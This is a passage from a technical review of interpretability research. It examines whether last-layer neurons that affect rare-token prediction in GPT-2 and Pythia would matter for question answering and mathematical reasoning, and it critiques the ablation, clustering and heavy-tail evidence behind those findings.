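# Whether neuron specialisation found in next-token prediction carries over to question answering and mathematical reasoning

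## What does it mean for a neuron to specialise, and for that to carry over to a task?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Many thousands of small units called neurons do part of this computation, and some researchers study whether single neurons or small groups of them have particular roles. For example, in *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) found a few neurons in the last layer of several small models that had an unusually strong effect on the prediction of rare tokens, those that seldom occur in training text.

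They measured that effect on ordinary web text. Most people want a language model to do something else, such as answer a question or solve a mathematics problem, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that whether their findings bear on such tasks "remains an open question". A follow-up paper, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), still lists the effect on question answering and reasoning as untested. Before anyone can test it, "specialise" and "carry over" need defining, because researchers use both terms in several senses.

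### From text to a probability

A language model works on tokens: whole words, fragments of words, digits, punctuation marks. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 of them. The model turns each token of the input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, and this running sum is the residual stream. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, or feed-forward block, then works on each position separately:

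$$h = \phi(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,h + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream after rescaling, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are matrices of learned weights, and $b_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ are learned constants. The function $\phi$ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. A neuron is one entry of the vector $h$, and its value for a given token is its activation. Each neuron adds a fixed direction, its column of $W_{\text{out}}$, to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

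After the last layer, the model rescales the vector once more (LayerNorm) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total to produce probabilities that sum to one. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

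Pre-training adjusts all the weights to lower this loss over an enormous body of text. Developers usually follow it with post-training on instructions, human preferences or problems with checkable answers. The rare-token studies used GPT-2 and Pythia, two model families that had only been pre-trained.

### Active, predictive, needed

The weakest claim one can make about a neuron's specialisation is that it is active on some kind of input. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis, 2024) recorded only whether each neuron activated, in models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text, while many others responded to one particular token or short sequence of tokens. Recording activations is informative and takes little compute, but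 a neuron could activate on every digit of a sum without the answer depending on it.

A neuron may also predict an outcome, which researchers usually test with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to recover some property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural. But a neuron can contain information that the model doesn't use. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three ways of ranking neurons in a multilingual model, across nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes. The ranking that best identified neurons the model used did not do especially well on probe accuracy. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap in a 9-billion-parameter model that judged statements true or false, using directions in activation space rather than neurons. Only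 about 12 per cent of the directions that mattered most to a truth probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared directions flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on the number removed, compared with 6 per cent for directions that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for random ones.

To show that the model needs a neuron, someone has to intervene on it. The rare-token studies took their method, mean ablation, from Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They replace the neuron's activation with its average over a reference text and leave everything else alone. For neuron $i$ in the last layer, with activation $n_i$, average activation $\bar{n}_i$ and output direction $w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$, the final vector $x$ becomes

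$$\tilde{x}^{(i)} = x + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\,w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$$

The model then turns $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$ into probabilities as usual. The loss change of the neuron is the average size of the resulting difference in loss:

$$\Delta\text{loss}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}^{(i)})\,\big|$$

These formulas give a neuron whose activation never varies a loss change of exactly zero, however large its constant contribution, because $\bar{n}_i - n_i$ is zero. They also take the absolute value of the change in loss, which removes its sign. Suppose a neuron lowers the loss by 0.1 on half of the tokens and raises it by 0.1 on the other half. It scores 0.1, although the model would predict the text equally well on average without it. A high loss change therefore means that the neuron affects the prediction, but not necessarily that it helps.

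Ablation can give a clean result. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) traces the choice of "an" before a vowel to six neurons in six layers. Removing these neurons disrupts the choice, but removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the tested layers does not.

A null result from ablation is harder to interpret, since other neurons may carry the same information. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) tested a classifier that detects machine-written text from a model's activations. Mean-ablating the 53 to 92 neurons selected as most useful for spotting GPT-4's writing lowered the classifier's accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, because thousands of remaining neurons were correlated with the ones removed. The experiment does not show how the ablation would affect the language model's own output.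 Liu (2025) acknowledges in *No Clustering, No Routing* that the rare-token work may have the same problem, because ablation measures necessity and may overlook redundancy.

A neuron is specialised if it is selective, meaning that it has a larger effect on one class of input than on another. A neuron that the model needs for everything is important but not specialised. The classes can be kinds of token, such as the rare and common tokens that Liu and colleagues compare, or whole tasks, as when an ablation impairs arithmetic but not grammar. A neuron's selectivity for rare tokens does not show whether it is selective for a task, since a single question can contain both rare and common tokens.

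### The same procedure under a different test

A language model answers questions and solves mathematical problems with the same machinery it uses to predict any other text. It produces a token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Only the complete answer is marked right or wrong. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) poses all 46 of its tasks, from subject-verb agreement to social reasoning, as next-token prediction. The last-layer neurons help compute every token of every answer, so some carry-over is plausible, but three things change between web text and a task.

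One difference is the input text. The rare-token studies sampled about 25,000 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages, while a set of mathematics problems has a very different mix of words, digits and symbols. This difference also affects the ablation, because $\bar{n}_i$ is an average over some reference text. If a neuron's activation is usually different in mathematics than on web pages, replacing it with the web average gives the neuron an unusual value instead of only removing its variation. An experimenter has to choose the reference text, and that choice could change the result.

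The scoring changes too. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists the options, and a program typically takes the most probable option letter as the model's answer, even if another token is more probable. With four options, guessing earns 25 per cent. Exact match is stricter because it gives credit only when the model's answer agrees with the reference answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses the simplest form of exact match, in which the most probable token must be the target.

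For harder mathematics, the model usually writes out a whole solution, and a program extracts the final answer. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, allowed up to 1,024 tokens per problem and accepted a boxed result, a phrase such as "the answer is", or the last number. The model can vary its wording without affecting the result, but one wrong early step can ruin everything after it. The final answer is also a bad place to look for important neurons, because a neuron could be vital to the reasoning and barely change the loss on the answer. Across four models, Mishra measured a loss of between 0.00009 and 0.0036 on the answer tokens, because the written reasoning had normally stated the answer already. With the reasoning removed, the loss rose by 1.24 to 1.65.

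The same model scores differently on the same problems when the format changes. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model scored 54.2 per cent when it gave only the answer, 51.2 per cent with an explanation, and 64.6 per cent in multiple-choice form. A drop of a few points after an ablation therefore means little unless the format was the same before and after.

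The model is often different as well. Mishra's four models had all gone through post-training, which alters the weights, so a neuron with a known role after pre-training may have a different role when the model is tested on mathematics. Researchers can't always avoid this by testing models that have only been pre-trained. Han and colleagues found that GPT-2 did no better than chance on their reasoning tasks, which left no above-chance accuracy for an ablation to reduce.

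### Four ways a role could carry over

In the simplest sense, specialisation carries over if there is *overlap* between the neurons with the largest effect on rare tokens in web text and those with the largest effect on the task. This overlap has to be compared with chance. Two random selections of $k$ neurons out of $d$ share $k^2/d$ on average, which gives 13 for Antverg and Belinkov, who took the top 100 of 768. In a layer of 5,000 neurons, two random sets of one per cent would share half a neuron on average, so even a handful in common would be notable. The ranking method also matters. Many researchers use attribution patching, which estimates from gradients what would happen if a neuron took the value it has on a contrasting input. Han and colleagues follow these estimates with real ablations. Overlap also needs a check for selectivity, since neurons that affect every prediction will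 rank high on any task.

Transfer of *shape* is a different matter. When Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by loss change, the middle of the ranking followed a power law,

$$\log|\Delta\text{loss}| \approx -\kappa\,\log(\text{rank}) + \beta$$

where $\kappa$ is the steepness of the decline and $\beta$ its height. The neurons at the top lay above that line. Someone could repeat the exercise on the text of mathematics solutions and find the same pattern with entirely different neurons at the top. That would say something about how these models organise themselves and nothing about whether the rare-token neurons matter for mathematics. In practice shape is a question about loss. On 500 problems one answer is worth 0.2 percentage points, and most single-neuron ablations would probably change no answers at all, which leaves no curve to fit.

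What most readers will want to know about is *damage*, that is, whether ablating the neurons lowers accuracy on the task. This requires a control, because removing any set of neurons may do some harm. Li and Subramani ablate a random set of the same size and composition and define

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with control ablated} - \text{accuracy with chosen set ablated}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

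If a model scores 80 per cent intact, 76 per cent after the control ablation and 60 per cent after ablation of the chosen neurons, necessity is 0.2. A random control is too weak a comparison for rare-token neurons, because researchers select these neurons for the strength of their effect. The comparison set should be similar in both number and strength of effect.

Removing neurons that play a role in next-token prediction does not necessarily damage performance on another task. The last layer also contains entropy neurons, which change how confident a prediction is but rarely change which token ranks first. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) provides more direct evidence. They trained one probe to predict whether a 7-billion-parameter model would solve a problem and another to predict the next token. For each probe, they then set the most important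 one per cent of units in a layer to zero. Accuracy on MATH500 was 75.2 per cent before any units were removed. Averaged over four layers, it fell to 20.3 per cent without the success probe's units and was 76.4 per cent without the next-token probe's units. This result means that damage cannot be assumed, but it does not show that rare-token neurons are irrelevant to mathematics. The units were coordinates of the hidden state instead of MLP neurons, they came from layers 2 to 5, and they were selected by a probe, which makes them predictive in the sense above.

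The most demanding sense is *gain*, where amplifying some neurons or suppressing others raises accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest something close to this when they ask whether interventions could make models more efficient or easier to control. Breaking a computation is generally easier than improving it, so evidence of damage is weak evidence for gain. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) measures the two separately. On the first of its two scores, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, its method beat the best rival by 12 per cent at degrading task performance and by 4 per cent at enhancing it. On the 13-billion-parameter version, it led by 18 per cent at degrading performance, while three methods were about equal at enhancing it.

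## What did the studies of rare-token neurons find, and how firm is it?

Nearly all the evidence on rare-token neurons comes from three papers written or co-written by Jing Liu of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. *Emergent Specialization* appeared in May 2025, and *No Clustering, No Routing* and *Distributed Specialization* followed in September. All three report that a few neurons in the last layer affect the prediction of rare tokens more than the general trend among neurons would suggest. This seems plausible for the small models studied, but it is much less clear that these neurons are specialists, meaning that they do more for rare tokens than for common ones.

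### How the ranking produces three regimes

The procedure starts with 25,088 tokens of web text from C4. Liu and colleagues studied the last MLP layer because its output goes directly to the unembedding matrix, so no later layer can alter what a neuron contributes. Pythia suited them because its developers released its training text and copies of the models saved at many points in training. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so *Distributed Specialization* estimated token frequencies for the GPT-2 models from OpenWebText, a public imitation of that text.

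The researchers mean-ablate one neuron at a time, measure the loss change on rare tokens, and rank the neurons by the result. They fit the power law (on logarithmic axes, a line with slope $-\kappa$ and height $\beta$) to the middle of the ranking, extend it to the top ranks, and calculate how far each neuron lies above it:

$$\delta(r) = \log|\Delta\text{loss}(r)| - \big(-\kappa \log r + \beta\big)$$

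With natural logarithms, a $\delta$ of 0.5 means that the neuron at rank $r$ has 1.65 times the effect that the line predicts. The plateau is the run of top ranks where $\delta(r)$ stays above some positive value. The name is slightly misleading, because the effect of these neurons still falls with rank at roughly the usual rate, and only $\delta$ stays high.

In Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, the plateau contains 1.7 per cent of the last layer's neurons, or about 70 out of 4,096. Another 10.9 per cent follow the power law. The effect of the remaining 87.4 per cent falls much faster than the power law and is close to zero.

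The papers give quite different sizes for the plateau. *Distributed Specialization* puts it at around one per cent of neurons, while Liu describes the top 15 to 20 neurons, which is less than half of one per cent of the layer in either of that paper's models. This may be partly because the plateau has no sharp edge. Liu and colleagues located the boundaries between regimes with an algorithm that looks for abrupt changes in slope, followed by manual inspection. But they acknowledge that the slope doesn't distinguish the plateau from the power-law regime, so the one per cent figure is only a rough estimate.

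The bulge develops during training. Early on, $\delta$ is close to zero at every rank, so the power law fits the top neurons as well as it fits the middle ones. Later the top four or so rise above the line, and by the end roughly the top 20 do. Liu and colleagues also found a sharp bend where the rapid decay begins, which they compare to a second-order phase transition in physics, where a quantity changes smoothly but its rate of change jumps. This is only an analogy so far, because a bend in a ranked list doesn't show that the jump sharpens as the system grows, which is how physicists establish such transitions.

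Both September papers add a comparison with common tokens. Liu found that neurons' effects on common tokens followed a power law with $\kappa = 1.84 \pm 0.12$ and no plateau, whereas the top neurons for rare tokens had a $\delta$ above 0.5. Liu and colleagues report the same contrast in several sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia. Without this contrast, the plateau seen for rare tokens could be a feature of any ranking of neurons.

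### One module or a scattered team

The September papers also examine how the rare-token neurons are organised, and both favour a distributed hypothesis over a modular one. Under the modular hypothesis, rare tokens have their own discrete cluster of neurons, and particular attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) direct information to it. Mixture-of-experts models are deliberately built in a similar way, with a router that sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Under the distributed hypothesis, training has adjusted scattered neurons to act together, and rare tokens reach them through the same attention as all other tokens.

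One piece of evidence that rare-token neurons act together is their effective dimension. Liu and colleagues recorded the activations of a group of neurons over many contexts and counted how many independent directions were needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance. They divided this count by the number of neurons, so a lower ratio suggests more coordination. In Pythia-1.4B the ratio was 0.74 for rare-token neurons and 0.89 for random ones, and it was lower for rare-token neurons in all five models. The gap widened with model size in both model families, which fits their suggestion that specialisation strengthens with scale.

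This measure can fall without any coordination, because it uses the covariance matrix, in which neurons with higher variance count for more. For example, if nine of ten independent neurons have a variance of 1 and the tenth has a variance of 91, five directions account for 95 per cent of the total variance, a ratio of 0.5. With equal variances, all ten directions would be needed. Mean ablation favours high-variance neurons, since fixing a neuron at its average hardly changes the loss if the neuron barely varies. The top of the ranking may therefore contain some neurons with very large variances, which would lower the ratio on their own. Rescaling every neuron to the same variance first would remove the problem.

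The direct measurements of similarity seem to disagree. *Emergent Specialization* reports in its main text that the activations of rare-token neurons have an average cosine similarity of about 0.41 within a group, against 0.03 for random neurons. In its appendix, the average Pearson correlation is only 0.004 to 0.036 for neurons that boost rare tokens and 0.011 to 0.052 for neurons that suppress them. In GPT-2 Large, both groups were slightly less correlated than the random neurons.

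The two measures can both be right. Pearson correlation subtracts each neuron's average before comparing two neurons, and cosine similarity doesn't. If every neuron in a group has an average activation equal to $m$ times its standard deviation, and the correlation between two neurons is $\rho$, then

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\rho + m^2}{1 + m^2}$$

With $\rho = 0.04$ and $m = 0.8$, this gives 0.41, so a steady offset from zero could produce the entire larger figure. In that case, the neurons' activations would mostly stay on the same side of zero all the time, rather than rising together when a rare token is due. Mean ablation leaves a steady offset in place, so the offset would not contribute to the loss change used to select the neurons. The paper's statement that rare-token neurons avoid activating alongside other neurons has even less support, because the correlations between boosting neurons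 and random ones are between -0.004 and 0.005.

### Why two opposite-looking results led to the same conclusion

To test for clusters, the September papers treat each rare-token neuron as a node in a network and link neurons whose activations are related. An algorithm then divides the network into communities and gives the division a score, known as modularity. One way to write it is as a sum over the communities $c$:

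$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{W_c}{M} - \left(\frac{K_c}{2M}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $M$ is the total strength of all links in the network, $W_c$ is the total strength of the links inside community $c$, and $K_c$ is the sum of its members' link strengths, which counts each internal link twice. The first term is the share of link strength that lies inside the community, and the second is the share expected there by chance. A high $Q$ means that links inside communities are stronger than expected by chance.

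Liu obtained values of 0.03 to 0.11 for rare-token neurons and 0.04 to 0.09 for random ones, with no significant difference. In *Distributed Specialization*, the values are 0.27 to 0.39 for rare-token neurons and 0.15 to 0.19 for random ones. The levels are not comparable between the two studies because the networks differ. Liu linked neurons by correlation, dropped links weaker than 0.1, examined boosting and suppressing neurons separately, and used a version of $Q$ that treats positive and negative links differently. *Distributed Specialization* links neurons by mutual information, which is never negative and also picks up relationships that correlation misses.

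A change of measure doesn't explain the second result, though. *Distributed Specialization* applied the same procedure to both groups, and the rare-token neurons came out more modular in all five models, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. Liu and colleagues call the pattern inconsistent and conclude that the neurons are distributed, because only one difference, in Pythia-2.8B, was statistically significant. But the lack of a significant difference in the other models doesn't show that the two groups are alike. If there were no real difference, all five models would differ in this direction about 3 per cent of the time, or somewhat more often given how similar the models are. It is also unclear which models some of these results come from, since the text gives Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M the values that the table gives the 1-billion and 1.4-billion versions.

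A deeper problem with the test is that the network contains only rare-token neurons, so a high $Q$ would show that they split into subgroups, not whether they form a module apart from the rest of the layer. If they did form one tight module, with every neuron linked equally to every other, the highest possible $Q$ would be zero, and a researcher using this test would report no clustering. A proper test would include the layer's other neurons and check whether the rare-token neurons end up in a community of their own. "Spatially distributed" also means little for an MLP layer, because its neurons have no location. Reordering them, along with their weights, doesn't change what the layer computes.

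The evidence against special routing is a little better. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens were highly correlated ($r = 0.89$) and about equally concentrated, with Gini coefficients of 0.34 and 0.32, where 0 means attention is spread evenly over the preceding text. The activation of rare-token neurons also doesn't seem to depend on any single attention head. In Pythia-410M, Liu found that removing the most influential head reduced it by 7.8 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent for a random head and 42.1 per cent for all the heads in a layer. Results in GPT-2 XL were very similar.

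Still, if routing is selective, a head should matter more when the next token is rare, and the ablation results don't separate rare tokens from common ones. The choice of layers is also odd, because Liu's appendix specifies layers 20 to 30, which are in the middle of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, while *Distributed Specialization* examines the last two. Both papers print identical figures for the attention patterns, including the standard deviations and the p-value, although they define rare tokens differently and list different models. It is safest to count those figures as one measurement.

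### Heavy tails and weak controls

The last kind of evidence comes from the weights themselves. Heavy-tailed self-regularisation is a theory that links useful learning to the eigenvalues of a network's weight matrices. A layer that has learned a lot should have a few eigenvalues far larger than the rest. Liu and colleagues took the weights of a group of neurons, computed the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of their correlation matrix, and estimated how heavy the tail is from the $k$ largest:

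$$\alpha_{\text{Hill}} = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_k}\right]^{-1}$$

A lower exponent means a heavier tail. The exponent ranged from 1.57 to 4.30 for rare-token neurons and from 6.37 to 9.33 for random neurons. This gap was large in all five models, and it developed during training. However, the paper describes values below 2 as typical of heavy tails, and only three of the ten rare-token groups are below 2, all of them groups of suppressing neurons in GPT-2 models. The estimates must also be imprecise, because each group in the correlation analysis had 50 neurons, which gives only 50 eigenvalues, and the formula uses just the largest of these.

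Random neurons are a poor comparison group for interpreting this gap. In Pythia-410M, 87.4 per cent of the layer has almost no effect on rare tokens, so a random group of 50 would contain about 44 such neurons. The studies are therefore comparing strong neurons with mostly weak ones. Strong neurons may well have longer weight vectors and larger swings in activation, whatever kind of token they affect, and a mixture of long and short vectors is enough to spread out the eigenvalues. A better control would be the neurons with the largest effect on common tokens. If they had equally heavy tails and an equally low effective dimension, these properties would be signs of influence in general rather than of a specific role in predicting rare tokens.

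### What counts as rare

The three papers share a term but not a definition, and one of them has two.

| Paper | Rare tokens | Common tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Specialization* | Below the 50th percentile of frequency, and correctly spelled English words | No comparison |
| *No Clustering, No Routing*, main text | Below the 50th percentile | Above the 50th percentile |
| *No Clustering, No Routing*, appendix | Fewer than 100 occurrences in OpenWebText | More than 10,000 occurrences |
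| *Distributed Specialization* | Below the 15th percentile, but above an "elbow" in the frequency curve | Above the 15th percentile |

A token at the 30th percentile is rare in the first two papers and common in the third. "The 50th percentile" is also ambiguous. If it refers to the vocabulary, half of all distinct tokens are rare, but they make up only a small part of running text, so few of the 25,088 sampled tokens would qualify. If it refers to the sampled text, which would fit Liu's aim of two groups of equal size, "rare" covers everything except the few hundred most frequent tokens, including many ordinary words. The number of rare tokens left after filtering would show which reading is correct, but the papers don't report it.

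Liu and colleagues excluded tokens beyond the elbow, the point where the frequency curve turns down steeply, as noisy and unstable, and they report that these tokens behaved inconsistently across their analyses. The choice is defensible because a model may have seen such tokens too seldom to learn anything about them, but it leaves out the rarest tokens, where one might expect specialised neurons to matter most. The spelling filter in *Emergent Specialization* has a similar drawback, as it probably removes many names, abbreviations and fragments of technical words.

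Liu and colleagues say the pattern held qualitatively when they varied the percentile, which would make the plateau more credible than if it depended on a single cut-off. Without the numbers, though, readers can't tell whether the same neurons were on the plateau each time.

### Do these neurons do less for common tokens?

Liu concludes that rare-token neurons are "largely inactive during common token processing". That would make them specialists, but none of the three papers contains the measurement needed to support it. The papers compare the shapes of two neuron rankings, one for rare tokens and one for common tokens, which doesn't show whether the same neurons are at the top of both.

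A ranking of neurons by effect can lack a plateau and still have very powerful neurons at the top. On a power law with a slope of 1.84, the first neuron has 69 times the effect of the tenth. The published curves would look no different if the same 20 neurons led the rankings for both rare and common tokens and had a large effect on both, as long as they were slightly above the power-law line for rare tokens and exactly on it for common ones.

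The common-token curve may not be as straight as the reported fit suggests, either. Liu reports that the line explained 94 per cent of the variance ($R^2 = 0.94$) and that 95 per cent of neurons lay within 0.1 of it. If both figures cover the whole layer, the remaining 5 per cent must miss the line by a root mean square of about 2 in natural logarithms, or about 0.8 in base-ten logarithms. Both exceed 0.5, the deviation that marks the plateau for rare tokens. These neurons may well be at the bottom of the ranking. A related abstract by Liu and colleagues on the NeurIPS 2025 website describes a rapid-decay regime for common tokens too, whereas *No Clustering, No Routing* describes a pure power law.

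Simply comparing the loss change of each neuron on rare and common tokens would not be enough, because the same push on the logits changes the loss more when the token is improbable. If an ablation lowers only the correct token's logit, by a small amount $a$, the loss rises by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (1-p)\,a$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to that token. The increase is $0.1a$ for a token with a probability of 0.9 and $0.99a$ for one with a probability of 0.01. Models usually give rare tokens lower probabilities, so almost any neuron would look more important for them. A uniform increase of this kind can't create a plateau, since it raises the whole curve and leaves $\delta$ unchanged. It would, however, make an unselective neuron look selective to anyone who compared the raw loss changes.

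The comparison therefore needs rare and common tokens to which the model gave similar probabilities. According to the appendix, Liu matched tokens on length, part of speech, position in the sentence and, where possible, syntactic role, but not on probability. If probability were matched too, a simple test would be to ablate the same neurons once and compare how much the model's predictions worsen for each group. Kong et al. (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, did something similar for grammar. They intervened on a small set of neurons, broke down the resulting increase in loss by part of speech, and found it concentrated in the words that give a sentence its grammatical structure.

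### Helpful, harmful or both

Liu and colleagues divide the plateau neurons into those that boost rare tokens and those that suppress them. Both kinds rank high because the ranking uses the size of the loss change and ignores its direction. Removing a suppressing neuron should make the model better at predicting rare tokens. The term "rare-token neuron" therefore means that a neuron influences the prediction of rare tokens, not that it stores knowledge of rare words. Some of these neurons could be token frequency neurons, which shift each token's logit according to how common the token is.

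The papers also differ in where they apply the absolute value. In *Emergent Specialization* and *Distributed Specialization* it applies to each token before averaging, so helpful and harmful effects add up. The formula in *No Clustering, No Routing* takes the absolute difference between two losses. If those are average losses, as the notation suggests, helpful and harmful effects cancel, and a neuron with an even mixture of the two scores close to zero. The NeurIPS abstract mentions a "loss increase", which would be a signed measure. These measures would rank neurons differently, and it isn't clear whether the research changed or only the description.

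Such mixed neurons exist in at least one of the models. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, examined the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small and found five neurons that almost always activate together. Setting all five to zero raised perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by only 0.2 per cent overall, but perplexity rose by 2.4 per cent in one kind of context and fell by 0.4 per cent in another. Balogh distinguished the contexts by counting how many of seven other neurons were active, with a low count marking places where the next token is hard to predict.

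The whole layer followed the same pattern. It raised the probability of the correct token by 0.187 on average when none of the seven neurons was active, and lowered it by 0.020 when all of them were. The study is a single-author preprint on one small model, but it suggests a rival explanation for the plateau. Rare tokens are usually hard to predict, so neurons that respond to uncertainty would have a large effect on them without responding to rarity itself. Matching tokens by probability would help separate the two explanations.

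Balogh's five neurons also show that ablating one neuron at a time can be misleading. Zeroing the most prominent one alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent. Neurons that duplicate each other like this may never reach the plateau, even if the model depends heavily on them as a group.

### Has anyone confirmed it?

Liu describes the results of *No Clustering, No Routing* as "correlational", which is too modest for the ablation results. Mean ablation is an intervention, and it shows that changing a neuron's activation changes the loss. The description fits the claims about organisation better, because coordination, clustering and heavy tails accompany a large effect but nobody has shown that they contribute to it.

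The rankings may be noisy. None of the papers reports splitting the sample in half and checking that the same neurons rank highest in both halves. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) searched for neurons that behave alike in two different language models, using between a thousand and 100 million tokens, and the set it found became steadily more stable as the sample grew. The researchers settled on 10 million tokens, about 400 times the 25,088 that Liu and colleagues used. Matching neurons between models is a different task from ranking them by ablation, so this doesn't show that 25,088 is too few. A good deal of noise could leave a power law fitted to hundreds of neurons intact, but it might change which neurons belong to a plateau of 15 to 20.

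Peer review offers limited reassurance. The ICML 2025 website lists *Emergent Specialization*, and the NeurIPS 2025 website lists *No Clustering, No Routing* and the related abstract, but the listings don't show whether these were main-conference or workshop papers. *Distributed Specialization* includes an ethics statement for ICLR, another leading conference, which suggests it was submitted there, but there is no sign of an acceptance or a later version. No independent group appears to have repeated the ablations, although Liu and colleagues say their code and data are available.

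*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test. It examined whether token frequency changes a model's circuit for a task in five Pythia models. A circuit here is a subset of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that is enough to perform the task. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, using words from four frequency bands matched for length. The circuits at first looked specialised, because those for different bands overlapped slightly less than repeated extractions from the same band, and in the four larger models the circuits for the lowest-frequency band were larger.

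The difference almost disappeared when the researchers tested each circuit on the other bands. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit improved accuracy on other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. The researchers call this "phantom specialization". To check that their tests could detect real specialization, they trained small models to follow two different rules depending on a cue. The circuits in those models differed in function as well as structure.

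This doesn't refute the rare-token papers. Bayat Makou and colleagues treated each MLP block as a single unit, so they would have missed any division of labour among the neurons inside it. Copying is also an easy test of rare words, because the answer is already in the text, and every model but the smallest was at least 92.9 per cent accurate in every frequency band. But the rare-token papers rely on a difference in structure between two frequency groups, which is the kind of evidence that proved misleading here, and they don't include the swap test that revealed the problem. The equivalent test would be to ablate the top neurons for common tokens and measure the damage to rare ones, then do the reverse.

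## When does a change in next-token loss change the answer?

Even if rare-token neurons are specialists, their effect on a task depends on whether a change in loss also changes what the model writes, which the rare-token studies didn't measure. An answer can stay the same after a large rise in loss or change when the loss is almost the same.

### A worked example

Suppose a model must complete "The capital of Ecuador is" with one of three tokens. Its logits (all the numbers here are invented) are 3 for "Quito", 2 for "London" and 0 for "Paris". The softmax gives "Quito" a probability of 0.71, so the loss is 0.35.

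If an ablation halves every logit, Quito's probability falls to 0.55 and the loss rises to 0.60. But Quito is still the most probable token, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can't change their order.

Suppose instead that the ablation adds 0.25 times each token's log frequency to its logit. Quito has a log frequency of −12 (about six occurrences per million tokens), while London and Paris are both at −7 (about 900 per million). Quito's logit falls by 3 and the other two fall by 1.75, so London now has the highest logit and the model gives the wrong answer.

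| Change | Quito, London, Paris | Probability of Quito | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 0 | 0.71 | 0.35 | Quito |
| All logits halved | 1.5, 1, 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Quito |
| All logits divided by ten | 0.3, 0.2, 0 | 0.38 | 0.97 | Quito |
| 0.25 × log frequency added | 0, 0.25, −1.75 | 0.41 | 0.90 | London |

Dividing the logits by ten does more damage to the loss than the frequency shift does, and yet only the frequency shift changes the answer. What matters is the gap between the leading token $a$ and its rival $b$. If an ablation multiplies all logits by $s$ and adds $c$ times the log frequency $\log f$, the gap becomes

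$$s\,(\ell_a - \ell_b) + c\,(\log f_a - \log f_b)$$

where $\ell$ is a token's original logit. The answer flips when this turns negative. Between Quito and London the original gap is 1 and the difference in log frequency is −5, so with no rescaling any $c$ above 0.2 is enough.

When two answers are nearly tied, a small change in loss can change the answer. With logits of 2.01, 2.00 and 0, lowering the highest by 0.02 flips the answer but raises the loss by only 0.01. Loss can also fall without improving the answer. If London had been correct, halving the original logits would have reduced the loss from 1.35 to 1.10, but the model would still have answered Quito.

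### Entropy neurons

Real last-layer neurons make changes of both kinds. Stolfo and colleagues, whose ablation method the rare-token studies borrowed, were investigating how models regulate their confidence. They measured confidence mainly by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates probability on a few.

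Entropy neurons are last-layer neurons with unusually large output weights that have very little direct effect on the logits. This is odd, because training normally includes a penalty on large weights, and weights that did nothing should shrink. The explanation lies in the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and when Stolfo and colleagues decomposed the matrix into its singular vectors, they found that roughly the last dozen directions had almost no influence on any logit. They call these directions the effective null space. For each neuron they computed the share of its output weights that lies there,

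$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert V_0^{\top} w_{\text{out}}^{(i)} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{out}}^{(i)} \rVert}$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the null-space directions. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into this space.

They affect the output through the final LayerNorm, which divides the residual vector by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its entries. Adding a vector $v$ from the null space leaves the undivided logits almost unchanged but makes the divisor larger, so all the logits shrink together:

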